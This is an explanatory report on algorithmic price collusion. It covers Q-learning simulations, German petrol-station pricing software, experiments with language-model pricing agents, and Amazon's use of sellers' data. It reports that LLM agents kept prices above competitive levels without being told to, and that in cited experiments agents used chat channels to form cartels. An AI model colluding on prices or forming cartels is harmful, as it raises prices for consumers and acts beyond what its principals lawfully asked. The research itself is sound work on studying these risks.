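The best-known simulations use Q-learning, a method from 1989 that is far simpler than a language model. The program keeps a table with a row for each possible situation and a column for each possible price. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of the total present and future profit from charging that price in that situation.

In each period, the program goes through four steps:

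1. It finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices both firms charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q in that row, but sometimes tries a random price in case another works better.
3. It records the profit and finds the row for the new situation.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves the rest of the table alone.

The update formula is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in the next row)]

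where s is the situation, a is the price charged and π is the profit. The learning rate α sets how far one new result shifts the estimate, and δ is the weight on later profits, as before.

Suppose a cell holds 6.00, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The program charges the cell's price, earns 0.33, and moves to a row whose highest value is 6.20. The cell's new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.33 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

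The last term of the formula makes collusion possible. A price cut may earn a lot today, but if the rival then cuts its own price, the program moves to a row with lower values. After enough repetitions, the estimate for cutting the price falls. The program can learn this without a theory of how its rival behaves, because the rival's last price is part of the situation.

### Two programs in a simulated market

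Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made two of these programs compete. Each sold a similar but not identical product that cost 1 per unit to make. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the first firm sold

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that undercuts its rival gains many, but not all, of the rival's customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reuses this market and puts the two-firm competitive price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93.

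The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each received both firms' prices from the previous period and its own profit. The two previous prices could combine in 225 ways, and with 15 choices for the next price, each program's table had 3,375 cells. Neither program had the demand formula or any way to exchange messages with the other.

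The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. In the main experiment, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, but only about 2 per cent after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and normally stopped each one when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured the result as a profit gain, where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The average gain was 85 per cent, which in this market means each firm earned about 44 per cent more than it would have under competition. When they varied the learning rate and the amount of experimentation, the gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

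High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and his co-authors waited until the programs' behavior had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both go back to setting prices as they had learned to. The table shows roughly what happened when both had been charging 1.78, with profits calculated from the demand formula.

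| Period | Price of the program forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| Next period | about 1.54 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |

The cut raised profit by about a tenth for one period, but the rival's response then wiped out the gain. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that had cut its price earned less overall than if it had not.

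Both programs set prices below the forced price, which would be odd if they were merely drifting back to normal. The program that had been forced to cut also lowered its price again in the next period, although its rival's last price was still high. Its table apparently already reflected its rival's coming response.

### Punishment or failed learning?

The programs learn slowly, and with mid-range settings they needed 850,000 periods to settle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a report that by 2018 a product's price on Amazon changed every ten minutes on average. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 16 years.

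Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in seconds before using it. But training beforehand helps less with pricing than with a game like chess, because each pair of programs develops its own way to coordinate. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. Most of the loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still mean more than a year at Amazon's pace.

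A more fundamental objection is that the high prices may come from poor learning. If a program rarely tries a low price while its rival's price is high, it may never learn that undercutting is profitable. According to Lee's summary, den Boer and colleagues (2022) and Abada and Lambin (2023) show that too little experimentation can produce results that look like collusion, and Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) trace such results to the learning rule. A firm could profit by replacing a badly trained program with a better one, but it would gain little from a better program if its rival punishes every price cut.

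In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every possible pairing. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller won every customer. Two copies of an algorithm called UCB, which estimates profits more optimistically for prices it has tried less often, stayed close to the highest price allowed, even though either copy would have earned more by undercutting the other. This is a clear case of failed learning. UCB learns only from its own profits and receives no information about the rival's price, so it could not have been punishing price cuts.

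The 2020 experiment included checks for this problem. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, so they should compete if they are learning properly. They very nearly did. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also priced close to the competitive level. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16 per cent, and most of that could be due to the limited choice of prices. In about half of the main sessions, each program had found its best response to the other, and in the rest the average loss from not doing so was well under 1 per cent.

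These checks make failed learning an unlikely explanation for most of the 85 per cent, though they don't rule it out. As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly instead of continuing to fall, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on how fast the programs learned. The punishment was also weaker when an extra competitor entered and left the market at random. In that case, the gain fell below 60 per cent and price cuts were often profitable.

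Other algorithms are much less likely to produce high prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. They also cite research in which the high prices from Q-learning depended on how much the algorithm experimented, its other settings, the type of market and whether both firms used the same algorithm. Lee, however, cites Klein (2021), who found similar collusion when firms take turns setting prices, and a 2021 follow-up by Calvano and his co-authors in which the programs could not monitor each other perfectly.

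Seeing a rival's price can even increase competition. Some algorithms in the 2026 experiment used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price. Two such algorithms reached the competitive price within 10,000 periods, while pairs in which neither did this took a median of about 600,000. According to Lee, Asker and colleagues (2024) also found that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, seeing the rival's price led to higher prices because the programs could react to what their rival had just done.

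The simulations also assume that firms leave their programs alone. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices were higher at first among those who had to hand over control completely, but fell in later rounds. Participants undercut the algorithm's prices or overrode its recommendations, and fewer chose to use it as they gained experience.

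Firms that leave their pricing programs alone may earn high profits without a slow learning period. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), a theoretical paper, considers sellers that commit for a time to a program that responds to rivals' prices. In every equilibrium of its model, at least one seller earns close to the monopoly profit or more. The risk of high prices therefore depends heavily on how often firms intervene, and the companies that sell petrol-pricing software say most of their customers let it run by itself.

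### What happened at German petrol stations

Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how widespread adoption affected competition in a real market. They had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in the stations' pricing.

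Two of them explain the method in an article with the same main title. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list four signs that a station has begun to use the software:

- the number of times it changes its price each day
- how quickly it responds to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices respond to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly they respond to the local weather.

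For each sign, the economists found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around when the software went on sale.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. For example, a station might buy the software because a nearby rival is about to close, which would have raised its margin anyway. The economists therefore used the behaviour of the station's brand as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology at all its stations, and that decision has little to do with local conditions at any one of them. Headquarters' decisions were not public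 either, so the economists used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some stations adopted, but rose by almost 40 per cent when all did, compared with markets where none had. These figures come from the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*. A 2020 draft gave 9 per cent for stations with competitors and 28 per cent for two-station markets where both adopted, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still uses the draft's figures.

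The pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only forecast demand better or timed fuel purchases better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Comparing stations with and without competitors also helps address the instrument's main weakness, which is that a brand may change other things when it introduces new software. A brand-wide change, such as a cheaper supply contract, would also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

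The evidence on how the software did this is weaker. Once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts quickly makes high prices easier to sustain, as in the two-firm example. But a quick response to rivals was also one of the four signs used to identify adopters, so the method itself produces part of this result. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative. Clark and Ershov say there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand they mention.

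The stations' pricing programs cannot have learned the way the programs in the 2020 simulation did, because 850,000 periods would take more than a century even at 20 price changes a day. The developers say they first train the commercial programs on past prices, sales and costs. The programs may also use faster methods or simpler rules for reacting to rivals, but the developers reveal little about how the programs work.

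### A live price feed required by law

The German pricing programs had excellent data. Since 31 August 2013, petrol stations have had to report every change in the price of standard petrol and diesel "in real time" to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, according to the authority's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. The unit passes the prices to apps and websites that help drivers find cheap fuel. Competitors can use the same prices to train their software and watch one another.

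The German state has in effect given everyone a view of prices across petrol stations, whereas Informed Sources in Australia sold a similar view only to subscribers.

The reporting rule alone cannot explain the rise in margins, because it applied to every station and began four years before the software became widespread. But the study cannot show whether the software would have had the same effect without the rule, since no station was exempt.

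Drivers and petrol companies see the same prices, but software can make better use of them because it can follow every change. A driver who checks an app at breakfast may find a different price on the way to work. In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said frequent price changes were making it "harder and harder for consumers to compare prices". By early 2026, stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight peaks.

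In April 2026, during an energy crisis caused by the war in Iran, Germany tried to make fuel prices easier to follow. Stations may now raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre in the first two weeks, with no clear change for diesel. It suggests that predictable prices may make tacit coordination easier. One possible reason is that a station no longer has to guess when its rivals will raise their prices.

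The finding is preliminary. The rule took effect everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected stations for comparison, and the effect was already fading by the end of the two weeks. In September 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, considered abolishing the rule, and the lower prices the rule's supporters had hoped for had not appeared, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). Austria has a similar rule but publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, so a station needs relatively low prices to be listed.

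### What confidential data could add

The 2020 simulation shows that high prices can arise even when firms see only each other's public prices and don't pool confidential data. An operator with access to its clients' private records could still make coordination easier.

A petrol station that sees a rival cut its price cannot tell whether the rival is trying to take its customers or has found cheaper fuel. Calvano and his co-authors left lasting changes in individual firms' costs out of their experiment, and they warn that such changes could make collusion harder to sustain. An operator that sees every client's costs and sales could tell why the rival cut its price.

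Pooling data matters even more where the prices customers actually pay are private. Every driver pays the price on the petrol station's sign, but RealPage's records also included rent discounts that landlords did not advertise.

A shared system could also avoid much of the process of learning to coordinate. The simulated programs lost most of their coordination when they were paired with a new partner, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. One program that sets prices for every station in a town has no unfamiliar partner to adjust to. It could also plan the next day's prices for all of them before any competitor sees a change.

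Something like this may already have happened in Germany. Harrington (2024) says that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that it is unclear how many competing stations used the same program, and that most such software runs in the cloud and constantly exchanges data with its supplier. Nobody appears to have shown that any supplier pooled its clients' private data. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of which stations use which pricing software. If margins rose only where competing stations shared a supplier, a firewall between clients' data might help, but it would do little if margins also rose where competing stations had different suppliers.

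## Language models as pricing agents

The German study could not establish whether competing petrol stations bought their software from the same supplier. In a simulation, researchers can choose each firm's software and what information it receives. Since 2024, several groups have run such simulations with pricing agents, which are language models assigned to set a firm's prices. The agents have often kept prices well above the competitive level without being told to. This has happened even when rivals used different models or did not have the same information about each other, although hiding rivals' prices has lowered prices more consistently than mixing models has.

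### The first experiments

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the two-firm market that Calvano and his co-authors had built for Q-learning. In that market, the cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price for 300 periods. The main data date from December 2023 and January 2024, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

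In each period, an agent received a text with four parts:

- its goal
- its cost, and a ceiling on sensible prices
- both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profits
- the notes it had written for itself in the previous period.

It then wrote an explanation, new notes and a price. The notes were its only memory beyond the 100 periods. The agents did not have the demand formula, could not exchange messages, and had no information about whether the rival was a person or a program.

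The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the agent's top priority. The first also told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more units sold.

Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. The second set's remark about lower prices gave the model no new information, because agents given the first set said the same when the researchers asked them. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

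A shopkeeper could write either set of instructions without thinking about competition law. Asking the model first would not have helped much, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

In their August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI has also since replaced. The results also held when demand fluctuated randomly, when one firm's product was more popular, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann found prices above the competitive level in their two-seller simulations, according to Stanford Computational Antitrust, which published their article.

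### Do the agents punish price cuts?

The agents in these experiments may have set high prices to avoid retaliation or simply because they played poorly. The same uncertainty applies to the Q-learning results. Fish and her co-authors searched the agents' notes for evidence. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one.

An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. Each trial also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the two kinds of sentence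 moved prices in opposite directions. The notes did affect prices, but the effect was small compared with the monopoly markup in this market, which is about 0.93.

In practice, the agents retaliated only weakly. With the first set of instructions, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period, rising eventually to about 0.02 if the first cut was permanent. If both firms charged 1.85 and one dropped permanently to 1.70, a response on that scale would bring the rival down only to 1.82. Under the market's demand formula, the firm that cut its price would then earn 9 per cent more permanently. A sudden large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction than this average. Still, these agents seem to have held back from price cuts that would have been profitable.

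### Same model or different models?

Lee ran the most detailed test of mixed markets, with four sellers instead of two. He used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. He turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down to its minimum and gave them a shortened version of the first set of instructions from 2024. He tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 periods.

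With four sellers, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. In the table, a profit gain of 0 per cent again means competitive profit, and 100 per cent means monopoly profit.

| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
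| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. It does not mean that the agents competed. The three combinations missing from the table each had two GPT agents, and their prices rarely settled.

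The mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31 per cent and the single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Which models were in the market mattered more than how many different models there were. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and then barely changed, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. Adding Gemini agents to a DeepSeek market roughly tripled the profit gain.

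The best evidence that variety helps customers comes from the market with one of each model, where half the runs ended near the competitive profit. But that market had only one Gemini agent holding prices up and one GPT agent unsettling them, so its low prices may be due to those particular models rather than variety. None of the other mixtures had an individually statistically significant effect after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

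Some of the high prices were plainly mistakes. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed stuck at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. A firm that cut its price to 1.90 would have earned about 15 times as much, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five, which left room for rivals to profit. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 while the Gemini agents charged 1.85, and the DeepSeek agents took a larger share of the profit.

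Two-seller experiments offer even less evidence that mixing models reduces collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) had pairs of agents choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, with 15 runs per pair. It graded their behaviour in tiers, with 3 and 4 the most collusive. Pairs running the same model (Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash) averaged 2.98, while pairs of different models averaged 3.22.

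Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, also found that rivals need not use identical models. They used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in the same two-seller market as Fish and her co-authors. Two copies averaged a price of 1.80 over ten runs. When one copy competed against a version less than half its size, the price was 1.78, but prices took more than twice as long to settle.

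Replacing one of the language models with a Q-learning program had a much larger effect. The price fell to 1.51 when the program had stopped learning and to 1.58 when it was still learning, and neither pairing settled within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of program cannot read each other's signals. But they had trained the Q-learning program against a copy of itself, and such programs lose most of their coordination with any partner they weren't trained with, even another Q-learning program. The unfamiliar partner may therefore explain the result just as well as the difference in method.

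A shared model could still make coordination easier. In the theoretical paper *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) argue that sellers who use the same model share its leanings, which can lead to stable high prices if the supplier rarely retrains it. Lee's identical opening prices illustrate how this might begin, since four sellers that all start at 2.50 have a common price without having discussed it. However, prices were low in Lee's all-DeepSeek market, where every seller used the same model.

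### Same information or different information?

Keppo and his co-authors also varied what each seller could see. Their argument starts from the temptation to cheat. Let G be what a firm gains by undercutting for one period, L what it loses in each later period once competition returns, and ρ the probability that its rival notices. Collusion then holds if the weight δ on next period's profit satisfies

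δ ≥ G / (G + ρL)

In the earlier two-firm example, G is about 127 and L is 112.5. The threshold is 0.53 if the rival always notices cheating, and it rises to 0.69 if the rival notices half the time and 0.82 if it notices a quarter of the time. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices should therefore be easier to cheat.

To test this, the researchers hid the rival's past prices from one of two DeepSeek agents, leaving it with only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In one typical run, the agent without the rival's past prices held its price at 1.60 while the other settled at 1.55.

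Bichler and colleagues made a similar change with Gemini 3 Flash, but hid the prices from both sellers. The table shows the results on one scale, where 0 per cent is the competitive price and 100 per cent is the monopoly price. The first two rows come from Keppo and colleagues.

| Model | Both sellers see the rival's prices | Rival's prices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (10 runs) | 73% | 23% (from one seller) |
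| GPT-5 mini (5 runs) | 186% | 136% (from one seller) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (5 runs) | about 100% | about 50% (from both) |

Prices fell in all three cases when they were hidden, but with GPT-5 mini they stayed above the monopoly level. The first two rows come from the same market and the same test, so the gap between them is probably due to the model. The word "fragility" in the paper's title describes the DeepSeek agents better than the GPT ones. Each condition had only five runs, but the GPT-5 mini prices varied little between runs.

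The DeepSeek agent without data chose a low price and stuck to it, but Coles raised its prices when it lost the shared petrol-price feed in Australia. How a seller behaves without data on its rivals therefore matters as much as the lack of data.

The information hidden in the experiments also differs from what RealPage collected. The agents could no longer see posted prices, which are public in many markets, while RealPage pooled confidential leases. Keppo and his co-authors present their result as support for the government's case against RealPage. The result supports the general idea that monitoring helps sellers keep prices up, but no agent received a rival's costs, sales or private discounts.

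### Different goals and different set-ups

A firm also chooses what its agent should aim for. When Keppo and his co-authors told both DeepSeek agents to care only about immediate profit, the price was 1.47, exactly the competitive level that such firms should charge. Pairing one of these impatient agents with a patient one raised the price to 1.62. The same mixed pair of GPT-5 mini agents averaged 2.00, still above the monopoly price, while two impatient ones charged about 1.05, barely more than their costs and well below the competitive level. GPT-5 mini apparently overreacted to its instructions in both directions.

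Bichler and his co-authors show how much the rest of the set-up can matter when the model stays the same. Their second market was the one from their tests of standard learning algorithms, where the cheaper firm wins every customer. The cost was 0.10, and customers would pay up to 0.36. Gemini 3 Flash set prices in two ways:

- In the first set-up, it chose a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices stayed high, and customers kept 15 per cent of the total surplus.
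- In the second, it received only a summary of its own results and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 or 50 periods. Prices fell close to cost, and customers kept 95 per cent.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the original two-seller market. Letting the model choose a range of prices instead of one made little difference. Replacing the detailed history with a summary lowered prices about as much as hiding the rival's prices did. The model discussed the rival in at least 96 per cent of its notes when it had the full history and could see the rival's prices, but in at most 6 per cent when it had a summary and could not see those prices.

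In mixed markets, however, prices stayed well above the competitive range, which ends at about 0.13, even when one agent could not see the other's price. When an agent with the full history faced one with a summary, the market price averaged 0.36 if both could see the other's price and 0.26 if the agent with the summary could not. In both cases, one agent held a high price while the other sold just below it. In the second case, the higher-priced agent also occasionally cut its price to win customers back. Each case was run only once, for 300 periods, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

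A firm might let a language model set its prices partly because the model may win customers from software that learns more slowly. The Gemini agent with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two firms' combined profit against four standard learning algorithms, in ten runs of 2,000 periods against each, mostly by charging less than its rival. The first firm to adopt such an agent may therefore lower prices in its market, even if prices would rise once all its competitors had one too. The advantage depends on the opponent learning slowly. In one match, a faster-learning algorithm that could use its rival's prices earned 71 per cent of the combined profit against a Gemini agent that had the full history.

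### More sellers

Keppo and his co-authors added sellers one at a time, all using the patient DeepSeek agent. They compared every result with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so their percentages understate how far prices in the larger markets were above the competitive level. The table uses each market's own competitive price, calculated from the demand formula.

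| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the researchers conclude that collusion did not emerge. But at the end of the runs, the lowest of the five prices still averaged 15 per cent above the competitive level, compared with only 3 per cent in the researchers' own benchmark. More sellers helped customers, but less than the original figures suggest.

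The number of sellers also explains some of the disagreement between studies. DeepSeek models look strongly collusive in the two-seller experiments but only mildly so in Lee's four-seller market. The models and instructions differed between these experiments, but collusion also fell within a single study when the number of sellers rose from two to four.

### From simulations to real markets

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. They have two to five sellers, each with one product and unlimited stock. Every seller knows its exact cost, which never changes, so a rival's price cut cannot be a response to cheaper supplies. Buyers follow a formula and do not haggle, stock up or look for sellers outside the simulation. Above all, no new firm can enter. High margins in a real market would attract competitors, and in the experiments prices fell once there were more than three sellers.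 Managers would also notice and step in if an agent priced itself out of the market, as some of Lee's did.

Because of other simplifications, the experiments may understate the risks of real use. The agents in the main studies could communicate only through prices. A LessWrong post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a simulated auction where agents had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices. Fish and her co-authors cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models also used other means of communication to collude. If firms give their agents access to email or messaging, the conditions would be closer to these two experiments than to the main studies.

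Slow learning is no longer much of an obstacle. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, but Lee's all-Claude markets usually settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods, or about two weeks for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

The behaviour of stronger models is harder to predict. Most of the experiments used small or cheap models because each run takes hundreds or thousands of model calls. A more capable agent might be better at keeping prices high, or quicker to see that undercutting would be profitable. Bichler and his co-authors tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in single runs. Without step-by-step reasoning, two agents charged the highest possible price and split the profit equally. When the agents used step-by-step reasoning, prices stayed nearly as high, but one agent took 96 per cent of the profit.

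Some companies already use generative AI to set prices. Fish and her co-authors give as examples the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Anthropic has let Claude set prices in a small real shop. But no study appears to have shown that a language model working as a pricing agent has raised prices in a real market. Keppo and his co-authors say these systems are too new to have produced public data on a useful scale.

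The closest evidence concerns AI pricing in general. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026, cited in Fish et al.) found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted it. That trend goes back to 2010, before companies could use language models for pricing. Firms whose markups were already growing may also have been more willing to buy new technology. A better test would compare markets before and after competing sellers adopted pricing agents. Researchers would need to know which model each seller uses, what data it receives and when the seller began using it, but companies rarely publish this.

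## Logistics: Amazon's seller data, TradeLens and LOGINK

Investigations in Europe and the United States have revealed a good deal about how Amazon's software sets prices and chooses products, information that few companies disclose. Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers and competes with many of them. Two other logistics systems have raised similar worries. The shipping company Maersk and the technology company IBM built TradeLens, which needed data from Maersk's competitors. China's transport ministry oversees LOGINK, a platform that collects cargo data from ports and companies. All three systems began before companies used language models as agents, but AI agents now do some of the same work for freight brokers.

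### What Amazon can see

When a small company sells kettles on Amazon, Amazon records how many shoppers view the kettle, how many buy it, what they pay and how many return it. If the company pays Amazon to store and ship its stock, Amazon also knows how many kettles are left and how quickly they are selling. It knows where the kettles it delivers go, and these can include orders the company receives through other websites. Amazon's retail arm may also sell the same kettle or one of its own.

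These records are valuable because launching a product is risky. If each launch costs $20,000 and one in five succeeds, independent sellers spend $100,000 per success. A retailer that can wait to see which products succeed spends only $20,000. Amazon's public rankings and reviews show which kettles are popular, but the private records also show exact sales and returns, which help Amazon estimate whether selling a particular kettle would be profitable.

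### Evidence that Amazon used the data

In October 2019, Amazon told Congress that it barred its own-brand business from using individual sellers' data to choose products or set prices. In April 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had used such data. The newspaper had seen internal documents and interviewed more than 20 former employees, according to a chronology by House Judiciary Committee Democrats. Fox Business' *Amazon says it doesn't use sellers' data after Wall Street Journal story* reports that Amazon responded that it did not allow this, though a ban doesn't show that employees obeyed it.

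The rule also had a gap, because Amazon let staff use aggregated data, which it defined as data on products with at least two sellers. The Journal described a report on a car-boot organiser sold by Fortem, a small Brooklyn company that accounted for 99.95 per cent of the product's sales. The remaining sales were returned items that Amazon resold, so the figures counted as aggregated even though they showed almost nothing but Fortem's business.

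The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was more concerned with Amazon's software than with disobedient staff. The European Commission's *Case AT.40462* (2022) describes a retail business where automated systems made most of the decisions, and identifies four uses of sellers' non-public data:

- deciding which products to start or stop selling
- setting prices
- deciding how much stock to order
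- finding successful sellers to recruit as suppliers.

The last use removed competitors directly. Each year Amazon recruited hundreds of sellers on each European site to supply its retail arm, and they stopped selling to shoppers themselves. Amazon's internal policy on confidential data was a much weaker barrier than a firewall, because every employee in its retail and marketplace businesses could technically open the system that held individual sellers' records.

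These were the Commission's preliminary conclusions, and Amazon disputes them. The evidence that Amazon's software had access to the data is stronger than the evidence on how much harm this did. The Commission found that in categories such as laptops and household appliances, Amazon's retail arm typically made 50 to 90 per cent of sales while offering only 2 to 15 per cent of the products. But a retailer that chose its stock from public best-seller rankings would also have a large share of sales from a small range.

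Amazon also had an advantage in the "Buy Box", the main purchase button on a product's page, which most shoppers use. According to the Commission, Amazon's own offer won the Buy Box more than 80 per cent of the time even when other sellers matched its price, rating and delivery speed. The retail arm might therefore have dominated sales of many products without any private data, and the sales figures cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

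### Which products Amazon entered

In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied from the outside which of its sellers' products Amazon chose to sell itself. They recorded more than 160,000 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon, and found ten months later that Amazon had begun selling about 3 per cent of them. It tended to choose products that sold well and had good ratings, and to avoid those whose sales took more effort from sellers to increase.

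Customers gained in some ways, since shipping costs fell and demand for the products rose. But the sellers who now competed with Amazon did less to expand on the site. This matters in the long term because a seller who expects Amazon to take over its successful products has less reason to look for new ones.

Zhu and Liu's results fit the claim that Amazon exploited private records, but they don't prove it, because Zhu and Liu identified the popular products from public pages and Amazon could have done the same. Zhu and Liu also studied Amazon selling the same products that independent sellers offered, whereas the Journal reported on own-brand imitations.

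### The EU commitments

In December 2022 the Commission closed its investigation by making Amazon's promises legally binding, without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. That promise lasts five years, until late 2027, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for breaking it, according to EUbusiness. A similar rule in the EU's Digital Markets Act has no end date.

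Amazon describes its safeguards in its *DMA Compliance Report* (2026). The company says it reviewed the data going into every automated system that chooses products, orders stock or sets prices for its retail arm, and that none of these systems now takes in sellers' non-public data. It has restricted employees' access to this data, and employees who make such decisions by hand must pass a training course every year. An independent trustee checks compliance and receives reports from Amazon twice a year.

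These measures are much stronger than the old policy because they apply to the software's inputs as well as to employees. The trustee's checks also matter, since sellers cannot inspect the systems themselves, but the public version of the report does not include the results.

Amazon may still use the data to run the store as a whole, for example to monitor the store's performance or study how Amazon's retail decisions affect it. The company therefore has to keep decisions about running the store separate from decisions about its own retail sales. A forecast of total demand for kettles helps a warehouse manager plan space, but it would also help a retail buyer decide how many kettles to order. The safeguards apply only in the EU, so an American seller has to rely on Amazon's general policies.

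### Project Nessie

In its complaint against Amazon, the FTC (2023) alleges that an algorithm called Project Nessie pushed prices up across the internet by using other online shops' habit of copying Amazon's prices. Nessie, Amazon's best-known pricing tool, did not depend on sellers' private data. The FTC dates it to 2014 in one passage of the complaint and 2015 in another, and says Amazon paused it in 2019.

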